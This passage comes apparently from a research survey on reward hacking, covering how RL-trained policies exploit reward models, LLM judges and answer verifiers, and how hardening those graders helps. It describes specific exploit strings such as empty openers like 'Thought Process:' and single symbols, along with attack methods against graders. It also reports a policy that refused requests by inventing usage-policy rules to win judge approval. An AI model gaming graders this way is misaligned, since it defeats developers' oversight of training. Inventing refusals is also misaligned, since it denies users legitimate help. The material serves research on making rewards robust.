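The small Skywork model failed both tests, possibly for related reasons. The attack strings consisted mostly of formatting and mathematical connectors such as "Therefore" and "Thus", while the policy learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. Both could exploit a model that rewards text for sounding carefully reasoned. Tiwari and colleagues did not test this by repairing the model against one exploit and then trying the other. An easy first check would be to count the attack strings' most common words in the policy's output before and after training.

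They did measure how much of the policy's gain depended on style. They had its solutions to the 2025 problems reworded without changing the mathematics, and scored them again. The base model's solutions averaged 0.246, the trained policy's 0.641, and the reworded ones 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = 43\%$$

The other 57% of the gain remained after rewording, but it was not real progress either, since the policy still got almost every problem wrong.

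In the edit tests, rewording lowered Skywork's scores by an average of only 0.02, compared with 0.169 here. The policy may have moved to text where style affects the score much more, which a test on ordinary solutions would miss. However, the edit tests used the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model, while the policy was trained against the 1.5-billion-parameter one. The smaller model was far more vulnerable to the attack strings, so it may also have been more sensitive to style from the start.

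### The model that resisted the attack and failed in training

Qwen's model is the clearest example so far of a reward model that withstands an attack but fails when a policy is trained against it. Within the first 100 steps, the policy earned a perfect reward by answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mathematics and therefore no mistakes.

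The attacker edited an existing text while the policy wrote its own, and this difference explains much of the result. The attacker had to leave the flawed solution in place, and the solution's worst step set the reward, so added words could help only if they changed the model's score for that step. The policy could leave out the steps altogether. Pang and colleagues' two-token summaries exploited their classifier in a similar way.

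The edit tests contained a hint of this weakness, because Qwen's score hardly depended on whether its input included the question. A sentence that fits any question could therefore be expected to score well. Testing very short or empty solutions would have exposed the exploit without using gradients.

Qwen's resistance to the attack is also less certain than it appears from the table. The search was meant to raise scores, but on the eight solutions used to build the attack strings, the average score fell from 0.658 with no added tokens to 0.437 with 100. The search therefore worked poorly, and a better one might find strings that work.

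The study has other limitations. Each set contained only eight solutions, and the researchers trained policies against only two reward models. The policy was also too small to solve competition problems, so it could hardly have raised its reward by getting answers right. A stronger policy could have earned reward by solving problems, and might have taken longer to find the exploit or missed it.

### Exploits that appeared in training first

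Two other groups instead started by noticing a policy exploiting its reward, then turned the exploit into an attack and tried it on other models.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failed training run in which the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was the policy and the 72-billion-parameter version was the judge. The judge received the question, the policy's response and a reference answer, and output YES or NO. During training, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence rose sharply. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the policy's responses were just "Thought Process:" and another 3% were "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of such empty responses as correct.

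This exploit is unsurprising given the theory. The KL coefficient was 0.01, so the 1 point gained by turning a rejected answer into an accepted one would offset the penalty for 100 nats of drift. Language models already open many solutions with phrases like these, so the policy only had to learn to stop there. The result behaves like a universal trigger made of common words, which should be among the easiest exploits for policies to find.

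Zhao and colleagues then made ten such strings: a blank space, three punctuation marks, three English openers including "Solution", and the equivalents of "Solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each as the entire answer to questions from five collections, mostly mathematics and general reasoning. The table gives the percentage of these empty answers that each judge accepted. The worst case is the highest percentage for any single string on any one collection.

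| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, the judge in the training run | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier, specialized for checking answers | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Newer models have since replaced these judges, but the failure is still informative because it was so broad. A policy trained against one judge found an exploit that also worked on models from several other companies, whereas Adv-RM's tricks barely transferred. The exploit did not depend on exact wording either, since the close variant "Let's do this step by step" fooled GPT-4o on half of the questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems.

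### What the empty answers had in common

Surprisingly, one judge accepts a colon, a Spanish noun and an English opener, which have little in common as text. Acceptance varied with judge size. Among Qwen2.5 models, the smallest accepted few of the strings, those with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters accepted many more, those with 7 and 14 billion accepted few, and the largest accepted many again. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the largest judges solve the problem themselves and then compare their own solution, rather than the policy's, with the reference answer, in which case the policy's response would hardly affect the verdict.

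They tested this by removing the question from the judge's input. For the 72-billion-parameter judge, the average acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to 0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, a collection of competition problems. This one change disabled all ten strings on these problems, which is good evidence that the strings exploited the same weakness. On a collection of open-ended questions, however, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is incomplete.

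Asking the judge to reason before answering and taking a majority vote over five attempts did not reliably help. This cut the same judge's acceptance rate from 51.4% to 5.3% on one general collection, but raised it to 95.5% on GSM8K.

Testing the 72-billion-parameter judge on ordinary responses did not reveal its weakness. On 500 responses that the researchers graded themselves, the judge agreed with them about as often as GPT-4o did. But those responses were real attempts at answers, which a collapsed policy stops writing.

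Zhao and colleagues also trained a more resistant judge on 160,000 ordinary graded responses and 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions, all labeled NO. The training data contained none of the ten strings. A 7-billion-parameter judge not trained for grading accepted the strings 12.6% of the time on average. Training on the ordinary responses alone accounted for most of the improvement, reducing the rate to 1.1%, and adding the opening sentences reduced it to 0.1%. Zhao and colleagues tested the new judges on the fixed strings and on ordinary grading, so the results don't show how well the judges would withstand a policy that keeps searching for new attacks.

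### Finding the same kind of string without a policy

The strings came from a training accident, so they are not evidence that an attacker would have found them independently. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) provided that evidence with a search that started from no known attacks. The search gives a language model a question and a cue that a solution follows, then collects the most probable continuations of up to seven tokens. It submits each continuation to the judge as a complete answer and keeps those that change the verdict from "No" to "Yes".

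All the candidates are text that a language model would readily write, so this attack is closer to what a policy can do than gradient-based attacks are. With "Okay,", one of the strings it found, the judge Qwen3-30B accepted 85% of the answers to MATH problems that it had correctly rejected. The attack and the policy training both found the same kind of exploit, a conversational opening with nothing after it, although they used different search methods and different judges.

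The discovered strings work much better when they replace an answer than when they follow one. When they replaced the answer, the strings together flipped more than 90% of verdicts in 22 of the 24 combinations of six general-purpose judges and four problem sets. When they were added to the end of a wrong solution, they flipped at most 23% of verdicts for the judges from the Qwen and Gemma families. An attacker who has to keep the original solution would have found these judges fairly robust, but a policy doesn't have to write a solution.

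Li and colleagues also trained policies against Qwen3-30B without showing them any of the strings. Five of ten runs on MATH and three of ten on GSM8K collapsed into answers that the judge wrongly accepted. Even when a judge fails under nearly every attack, half or more of the training runs against it can therefore finish without collapsing. One run without collapse is weak evidence that a reward is safe, and most of the studies here report only one run per reward.

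### A more accurate verifier that was easier to exploit

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied *verifiers*, which check whether a policy's final answer to a mathematics problem matches the correct one. Hand-written rules accept almost no wrong answers, but they reject many correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as 45° for π/4. The researchers therefore had a language model recheck every answer the rules rejected.

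They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model for this job. On difficult cases that the rules had rejected, its precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) rose from 0.68 to 0.73. Its recall (the share of correct answers it accepted) rose from 0.49 to 0.62.

The more accurate model did worse in policy training. The policy was again a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, trained without a KL penalty, and GPT-4o supplied the gold score. After about 450 iterations, the reward jumped while the gold score started to fall, and training eventually collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{", or with a long string of random-looking characters.

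In one case, the reference answer was 0.3 and the policy's answer was "{". The verifier's written explanation described the policy's answer as a set containing the number 0.3, and the verifier accepted it. It had filled in the missing answer from the reference, much as Zhao and colleagues suspected their large judges of doing.

The random characters also matter because this policy, unlike the attacker that Zhang and colleagues trained, found gibberish without a scrambling table. However, its target was much smaller and returned only a verdict on each answer.

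Huang and colleagues then built 13 types of attack, two of them based on what the policy had written. The others included hidden web-page code, instructions to the verifier, and statements that the answer was correct. They tried one example of each type on 471 problems. The table compares the results with ordinary accuracy and what happened in training.

| Verifier | Precision and recall | Average attack success | Exploited in training? |
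|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.68 and 0.49 | 12.3% | No |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 0.73 and 0.62 | 18.8% | Yes |
| General-Verifier | 0.90 and 0.86 | 7.7% | None reported |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.90 and 0.78 | 0.4% | No |

The most robust and least robust verifiers behaved in training as their attack results would suggest. With xVerify, the reward and the gold score never differed by more than 0.004. The result for the model in the first row is harder to explain. It accepted blank or single-symbol answers 23.6% of the time, not far below the fine-tuned version's 29.5%, and was about twice as vulnerable to gibberish as that version, yet the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to find the errors. It may also have been chance, since Li and colleagues' runs against a vulnerable judge often showed no exploitation.

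The two versions also differed in their input, since the fine-tuned verifier was given the question and the original was given only the two answers. Zhao and colleagues found that hiding the question makes a judge much harder to fool with empty answers, so the input may have mattered as much as the fine-tuning. The input cannot be the whole explanation, because xVerify was also given the question and withstood both the attacks and the training.

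Huang and colleagues recommend verifiers that give a verdict directly, such as xVerify, over those that write out their reasoning first, arguing that an attack can steer the written reasoning. But Zhao and colleagues' judge also gave only a YES or NO, and it accepted nearly every empty answer. xVerify's specialized training may be what protected it.

Published attack results for the same model can also conflict. Zhao and colleagues found that General-Verifier accepted a blank answer to 66.8% of MATH problems, but when Li and colleagues tried Zhao's ten strings on the same model and dataset, none worked. Li and colleagues also found that reward hacking persisted when General-Verifier supplied the reward, whereas Huang and colleagues reported no reward hacking. Different wording in the judge's instructions could explain much of this. If so, an attack success rate applies to a model together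 with its instructions, and may not carry over to a training run that uses different instructions.

### An exploit that also fools the gold score

All of these comparisons depend on a gold score that the policy has not fooled. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show how this condition can fail in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold score came from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They trained some smaller judges on its grades and written reasoning and others on its grades alone, then trained policies against those judges.

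The gold score eventually fell when the policy was trained against judges that did not reason, as it had for Gao and colleagues. It rose when the policy was trained against reasoning judges, which would normally mean the policy had improved. When the researchers read the responses, they found the policy was refusing to answer. It claimed that the request broke a usage policy, invented a rule that covered that particular request, and added an assessment that the refusal was appropriate.

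The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this 8-billion-parameter policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The smaller judges may have inherited the weakness from gpt-oss-120b, whose reasoning they had learned to copy, but that doesn't explain why the trick worked on GPT-4.1. The weakness is therefore probably common among models used as judges.

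Earlier policies had produced responses written to manipulate the score, so Liu and colleagues had added a rule to the judges' instructions to prevent them. This policy learned to evade the rule without seeing any published attack. Its closing self-assessment resembles an attack in Huang and colleagues' list, in which the response contains a claim that it is correct and a vague justification. Nothing in that list resembles the invented usage policy.

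## Training the classifier on attacks before optimizing against it

The verifiers that Huang and colleagues compared differed in size, training data and input, and any of these differences could explain why a policy exploited one and not another. A better test of whether attack robustness matters is to train two versions of the same reward model on the same data and harden one by also training it on attacked texts. The same policy then trains against each version. If it exploits the hardened version less, robustness is a plausible cause.

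As with any repair test, the result is clearest when the hardened classifier is no more accurate than the original on ordinary text, because a more accurate reward should produce a better policy whether or not anyone attacks the classifier. The test also has to measure exploitation directly.

### Four attacks and six ways of training

Tamber and colleagues ran the fullest version of this experiment, using reward models built on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They attacked the smaller one in four ways:

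- **Simple edits** insert, delete or swap characters, and duplicate, delete or swap words.
- **HotFlip swaps** use the reward model's gradients to choose replacement tokens.
- **Masked-model swaps** use words that a separate language model predicts would fit the context, much as BERT-Attack does.
- **Sentence injection** adds an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia or another web collection.

The edits and swaps succeed if they raise a worse response's score above a better one's. Sentence injection starts from the better response and succeeds if it raises that response's score at all.

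Three of the training methods change the text. The program makes one simple edit, HotFlip swap or sentence injection in each training response $y$, which gives $\tilde y$, and adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$w\,\max\big(0,\; r(x,\tilde y) - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

The penalty is zero unless the change raises the score, and the weight $w$ sets the strength of the training. A fourth method, *embedding perturbation*, shifts the tokens' embedding vectors in the direction that most increases the loss and leaves the text unchanged. The model then learns to rank the responses correctly despite the shift. A fifth method penalizes any difference in score between a response and its paraphrase. The combined method uses embedding perturbation and one of the three text changes, chosen at random for each response.

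The table gives attack success rates at medium training strength.

| Training | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Masked-model swaps | Sentence injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| HotFlip swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Embedding perturbation | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Sentence injection | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
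| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

The rates are high partly because each attack had a budget of up to 512 rounds of editing. Combined training raised the average number of simple edits an attack needed from 98 to 276, with failed attacks counted as 512. In a separate test on a search model, which finds passages relevant to a query, training on simple edits seemed to cut the success rate of such edits from 72% to 9% when the budget was small. With the full budget, the rate fell only from 99.7% to 78%.

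Combined training gave little protection against masked-model swaps, although the average number of swaps needed rose from 49 to 83. These swaps produce the most readable text of the three editing attacks, so they are the closest to what a policy could write. But some of the successful attacks may not be classifier errors. In one example, the worse response is a guide to building a generator of racial slurs. After 195 swaps, its last steps warn that sharing such content is dangerous and that generating it is illegal. The edited guide should score higher than the original, though perhaps not higher than the refusal it overtook.

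### Defenses that do not carry over

Neither training on simple edits nor training on HotFlip swaps did much against sentence injection, though training on simple edits did help against the swaps. Tamber and colleagues trained models at several strengths and calculated the rank correlation between training strength and robustness, where 1 would mean that stronger training always helped. For reward models trained on simple edits, the correlation was 0.86 for HotFlip swaps and 0.17 for sentence injection.

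Transfer in the other direction, from injection training to simple edits, was better. Injection training had a correlation of 0.64 with robustness to simple edits and cut the edits' success rate from 93.3% to 85.0%. But this did not hold for rerankers, which order search results. Training rerankers on injection slightly raised the success rate of simple edits, from 94.2% to 96.2%, and training them on simple edits slightly raised that of sentence injection, from 21.1% to 23.0%.

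A likely reason is that a model can resist misspellings and random swaps by giving damaged text a lower score, but an injected sentence is undamaged, so the model has to recognize that it is irrelevant. Sentiment policies also tend to write irrelevant but fluent text, so a classifier trained to resist only misspellings and token swaps might offer little protection against them.

### Policies trained against the hardened models

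Tamber and colleagues then trained policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using reward models of the same size. They compared ordinary reward models with combined ones at medium and high strength, and put all the rewards on a common scale before training. KL per token tended to be highest for policies trained against the ordinary models and lowest for those trained against the high-strength models.

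Gemini 3 Flash compared the 8-billion-parameter policies by judging pairs of their responses to 1,774 prompts from two public benchmarks. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that the first policy named in each column won and lost. The rest were ties.

| KL coefficient | Ordinary reward vs. no training | High-strength reward vs. no training | High-strength vs. ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
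| 0.01 | 55.5 to 39.2 | 57.7 to 37.3 | 46.5 to 42.5 |
| 0.02 | 52.5 to 40.3 | 55.1 to 37.1 | 45.8 to 38.9 |

The advantage in the last column is small but statistically significant at both settings. Medium-strength reward models gave almost the same advantage. Tamber and colleagues concluded that the hardened models are harder to exploit.

### Was robustness the cause?

Better accuracy on ordinary text could explain part of the gain at medium strength, where the model with 8 billion parameters averaged 67.8% on two standard tests, compared with 66.9% for the ordinary model. It explains less of the gain at high strength. The high-strength model averaged 67.1%, and its loss on held-out preferences was slightly worse than the ordinary model's (0.158 against 0.157), yet its policy still won. This is the study's best evidence that something other than general accuracy helped.

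It is harder to show that robustness caused the gain. More robustness might then be expected to help more, but the policies trained against medium-strength and high-strength models did not differ significantly. The benefit may level off, or the two models may have been about equally robust. Tamber and colleagues attacked only the 3-billion-parameter reward models and, of those hardened with a combination of methods, only the medium-strength version. They also trained no policies against models hardened with only one method, so the gain could have come from embedding perturbation, which smooths a model's scores in general.

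The evidence that the policies exploited the ordinary model is also indirect. Tamber and colleagues inferred exploitation from KL and the judge's preferences. They printed many attacked texts but none of the policies' responses, and did not report checking the responses for exploits. Their results suggest that exploitation was mild. On the judge's scale from −2 to 2, the ordinary model's policy beat the untrained policy by an average of 0.21 at a KL coefficient of 0.02, and by 0.29 with a weaker penalty of 0.01. If the policy had already been gaining reward mainly by exploiting the model's errors, weakening the penalty should have made its responses worse. The hardened models' advantage over the ordinary one should also have grown, but it shrank from 0.10 to 0.07.

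Both rewards therefore still seem to have been useful when training ended. A stronger test would continue training until the ordinary reward failed. Bukharin and colleagues did this, and policies kept improving for longer with their retrained reward model.

### More robust but less accurate

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) helps check the role of accuracy, because its robust reward model was worse on the ordinary benchmark. Wu and colleagues altered comparisons from RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better, including typos, paraphrases, extra quotation marks and misleading code comments. Reward models often changed their ranking. In the mathematics problems, the correct solution always presented its answer in one format and the wrong solution in another, and swapping the formats reduced one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

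They then trained a reward model to give a response $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$ similar scores:

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

Here $s$ is the human rating and $\alpha$, which they set to 10, is the weight on consistency. The table compares this model with one trained in the usual way.

| Category | Original accuracy, usual training | Original accuracy, robust training | Drop after changes, usual | Drop after changes, robust |
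|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 15.3 points | 7.9 points |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 16.6 points | 8.7 points |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 9.2 points | 5.8 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 20.7 points | 15.8 points |

The robust model nevertheless chose better responses. Wu and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. In a second test, they fine-tuned a policy on responses chosen this way. In both tests, a language model judge preferred the robust model's results, in up to 59% of comparisons. Greater accuracy on varied text might explain this, because the robust model was more accurate on the altered comparisons in every category except safety. Higher accuracy on the original benchmark cannot explain it.

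The search was also mild. Choosing the best of 64 responses moves the output at most about 3.2 nats from the base model, so the test provides little evidence about the extreme texts that long reinforcement learning can reach.

Wu and colleagues found that training on paraphrases also protected against quite different changes, whereas Tamber and colleagues found that it hardly helped. One reason may be that Wu and colleagues applied a fixed set of changes, while Tamber and colleagues searched for the most damaging ones. A policy also searches, so in that respect Tamber and colleagues' test is closer to what a reward model faces in training. The strength of the training may matter too. Tamber and colleagues gave the consistency term a weight of about 0.001 at medium strength, although this is not directly comparable with Wu and colleagues' weight because the scores have different scales.

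### Removing cues that ignore the request

A reward model can learn to favor features unrelated to the request, such as length or bold type. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, tried to remove all such cues at once by adding training data, a method that also did well in Bukharin and colleagues' comparison. In the added data, a response to the given request always beats a response written for another request, and two responses written for other requests tie. A long, well-formatted response to the wrong request therefore loses to any response to the right one, so length and formatting no longer predict the winner.

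Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2% with the new model, although accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The researchers then used each reward model to choose the best of several responses. The table gives the share of comparisons the chosen responses won against GPT-4, adjusted for length.

| Reward model | Best of 8 | Best of 64 | Average length, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
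| Ordinary | 36.9% | 40.5% | 2,992 characters |
| RRM | 47.7% | 62.8% | 1,770 characters |

Choosing from 64 responses instead of 8 optimizes harder against the reward model. This gained less than 4 points with the ordinary model and 15 with RRM. One would expect this difference if more of the ordinary model's top-scoring responses were exploits. The method for choosing responses is also the same in both cases, which makes this clearer evidence than a single comparison of policies.

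Most of the improvement may come from removing the preference for length. For policies trained with DPO, which learns directly from pairs of better and worse responses, the adjusted win rate was 33.5% with the ordinary reward model and 52.5% with RRM. ODIN, which separates only length from quality, reached 48.3%, a gain 78% as large as RRM's. RRM also had more than three times as many training comparisons as the ordinary model, and higher accuracy, so robustness was not the only difference.

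Liu and colleagues ran a smaller test with a planted exploit, like the 7 at the end of Pang and colleagues' Sudoku puzzles. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the preferred responses in the training data. They then added the phrase at random to new responses and had each reward model choose the best. RRM chose responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did, although nothing in its method identified the phrase as a trick. Because the researchers inserted the phrase themselves, the test does not show whether a policy would have discovered it.

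### Counting the exploits directly

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, measured three specific exploits instead of relying on a general judge: agreeing with users who are wrong (sycophancy), writing at unnecessary length, and passing visible programming tests without solving the problem (code gaming). They trained a policy called the Hacker to find high-scoring exploits in a reward model. They also trained a small network, the Auditor, to detect the exploits from the reward model's internal activations.

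In one comparison, the reward model was retrained on the Hacker's responses, and then a new policy was trained against it. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Reward used to train the policy | Sycophancy | Length in tokens | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary, no KL penalty | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Ordinary, with KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% |
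| Retrained with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Ordinary, adjusted by the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The third row is the right baseline if the policies trained against the retrained models also had a KL penalty, as in the paper's standard objective. Against that baseline, retraining on the Hacker's responses removed 54% of the sycophancy that training had added, 65% of the extra length and 29% of the code gaming. In the sycophancy test, the two policies were almost equally helpful, scoring 70.1 and 70.4, so a general improvement probably doesn't explain the drop in sycophancy. This is stronger evidence of reduced exploitation than a judge's overall preference.

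However, the Hacker is a policy trained on the reward, so the experiment shows that a reward model can learn to resist the exploits policies find, not that resistance to misspellings or synonym swaps would have had the same effect. Beigi and colleagues did not test their models against such attacks. They found that Adv-RM removed less of each exploit, and they attribute this to its known failure to detect biases that both of its reward models share.

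The Auditor did better still. It estimates the probability $A$ that a response is genuine, and the policy receives $r \cdot A^{\gamma}$ instead of $r$, where $\gamma$ is 2 or 3. In a test with 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, the reward model's average scores were 0.91 and 0.89, while the Auditor's were 0.89 and 0.21. The reward model's activations therefore contained information that its score did not reflect. The Auditor also stays fixed while the final policy trains, although Beigi and colleagues describe it as continuous protection and retraining as a one-time fix. Its access to the activations, or its repeated rounds of training against the Hacker, may matter more than that distinction.

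Training on one exploit protected best against similar exploits, as Tamber and colleagues also found. An Auditor trained on length reduced sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%. One trained on sycophancy reduced code gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on code gaming itself reduced it to 19.6%.

### Sentiment and toxicity classifiers

No published study seems to have hardened a sentiment or toxicity classifier against attacks and then compared how much policies exploit the hardened and ordinary versions. The closest experiment updated the classifier during policy training. *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards* (Liu, Neubig and Wieting, 2020) trained GPT-2 to reverse the sentiment of reviews while keeping their content. The rewards included a sentiment classifier's score and similarity to the original review. The policy received gradients from the classifier, so it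 was closer to a white-box attacker than most policies are.

On Amazon reviews, the policy exploited a spurious correlation in the training set, where "game" appeared 7,548 times in negative reviews and 58 times in positive ones. When the classifier stayed fixed, the policy wrote "game" 291 times while turning 500 positive reviews into negative ones, replacing whatever product the review was about. When the classifier kept learning from the policy's outputs, the count fell to 26. A separate sentiment classifier, trained on the same reviews, assigned the target sentiment to 83.2% of the first policy's outputs and 62.2% of the second's. This classifier had presumably learned the same correlation, which would explain why the policy that exploited it more scored higher.

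On Yelp reviews, a policy trained without two of the rewards for natural language put one strongly emotional word at the front and left the rest almost unchanged. The separate classifier accepted 95.2% of its outputs, but only 58.4% after the researchers deleted the first word. The added-word attacks on toxicity classifiers use the same kind of trick, and the word's position at the front resembles that of Wallace and colleagues' triggers. The match is clearer than any in the output of ordinary sentiment policies, probably because this policy had to preserve the original review. The researchers fixed the problem with a reward for fluency and an extra network that learned to recognize the policy's writing, so the result doesn't show what effect a more robust sentiment classifier would have had.

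*Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus* (2019) also kept retraining its style classifier on the policy's outputs, after finding that training it only once did not produce the desired style. Both studies trained the classifier on the policy's latest outputs, and neither tested whether making it robust to attacks beforehand would protect it.

*Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2024) introduces an attack that changes a few words to make toxic text pass as harmless to moderation classifiers. The attack succeeded more than 98% of the time against classifiers that assign several labels, and adversarial training improved robustness even to attacks not used in training. This training teaches a classifier to catch toxic text it would otherwise miss, which would help against a policy that disguises insults. It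 would not necessarily help in red teaming, where the known exploits are harmless replies that the classifier scores as toxic. It could even produce more of these false positives if it makes the classifier quicker to flag unusual text.

The side effects of hardening also depend on the data. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025), adding attacked examples to the training data raised accuracy on attacked text by 45.3 points for BERT and 58.9 points for RoBERTa when the classifiers were trained on ToxiGen. On the Jigsaw dataset, the same approach lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 6.1 and 10.9 points. Switching off two attention heads (parts of the network that pass information between words) in the Jigsaw classifiers worked at least as well against attacks and lowered accuracy on ordinary text by no more than 0.6 points, which makes it the kind of narrow repair that a test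 of cause and effect needs.

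## Comparing robustness scores with exploitability across models

The hardening experiments each compared a few versions of a reward model. Someone choosing among dozens of classifiers needs to know whether a score measured before policy training predicts how badly a policy will exploit each one. The score can measure accuracy (the share of ordinary comparisons ranked correctly), resistance to a fixed list of edits that should not affect the ranking, or resistance to an attacker that keeps searching until an attack works. Resistance to search ought to be the best predictor because a policy also searches, but nearly all published correlations concern accuracy.

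### How the gold score rises and falls

Gao and colleagues found formulas for the curve that such a score would have to predict. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the reward models that imitated it had between 3 million and 3 billion. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, whose gold score they set to 0. For choosing the best of $n$ samples and for reinforcement learning, the gold scores follow

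$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimization reduces the gain. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The exponential makes the reinforcement learning peak very sensitive to $\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 1, lowering $\beta$ from 0.30 to 0.25 moves the peak from 106 nats to 403 and raises the gold score there from 3.1 to 5.0.

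Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using searches of up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. The formula then correctly predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats.

The curves show averages over many requests, and single requests can behave differently. One request was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten samples, a 12-million-parameter reward model chose the correct answer, "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 samples, it chose a sentence about tornadoes with a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it chose a sentence about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer.

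### Size, data and held-out loss

Larger reward models were harder to exploit. With the policy and training data held constant, the same $\alpha$ fitted the reinforcement learning curves for all reward model sizes, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as size increased. Policies trained against larger reward models therefore peaked higher and later. Gao and colleagues interpreted the falling $\beta$ as improving robustness.

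More training data also raised gold scores and reduced exploitation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of different comparisons helped, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

Gao and colleagues suspected that a reward model's size and training data affect its exploitability only through held-out loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts preferences it hasn't seen. Two reward models with equal held-out loss would then be equally hard to exploit. Their best-of-1,000 results weakly supported this. If it held for all reward models, an attack success rate would add no information about exploitability beyond held-out loss on ordinary text. However, their reward models differed only in size and data, and none was specially trained to resist attacks.

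Policy size mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between reward and gold score, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

### Retraining between rounds

Developers often collect new preferences on a policy's outputs and retrain the reward model before continuing. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and $k$ rounds each cover an equal part of the distance $d$, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that the final gold score rises by $\beta d \ln k$. A second round therefore adds $0.69\,\beta d$, a third $0.41\,\beta d$ and a fourth $0.29\,\beta d$.

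*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The gap between reward and gold score narrowed with each round, and the gains flattened after about three, much as the formula suggests. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero beyond a KL of about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL when each round restarted from the base model.

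Training the reward model on the preferences from all rounds worked best, but some exploitation remained with every method. Policies that had already exploited the reward were hard to repair. When each round continued from the previous policy instead of the base model, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round.

Training these reward models on the policy's own outputs made them harder to exploit. Wolf and colleagues did not attack them, so it is unknown whether attacks would also have succeeded less often.

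### What accuracy would predict if errors were random

In the simplest case, the reward is the gold score plus independent random noise, and both are normally distributed around zero. Gao and colleagues proved that a text with reward $r$ then has an average gold score of $\lambda r$, where

$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, expressed accuracy under the same assumptions as an integral. It simplifies to

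$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{\lambda}}{\pi}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda = \cos^2(\pi \times \text{accuracy})$$

If a reward model ranked 75% of random pairs correctly, half of any gain in reward would be real. At 90% accuracy, about 90% would be. The gold score would never fall as the reward rose, and accuracy alone would determine exploitability.

Gold scores do fall in practice, so not all the errors are of this kind. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to texts outside the range of the reward model's training data. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons is weak evidence of how the model will score such texts.

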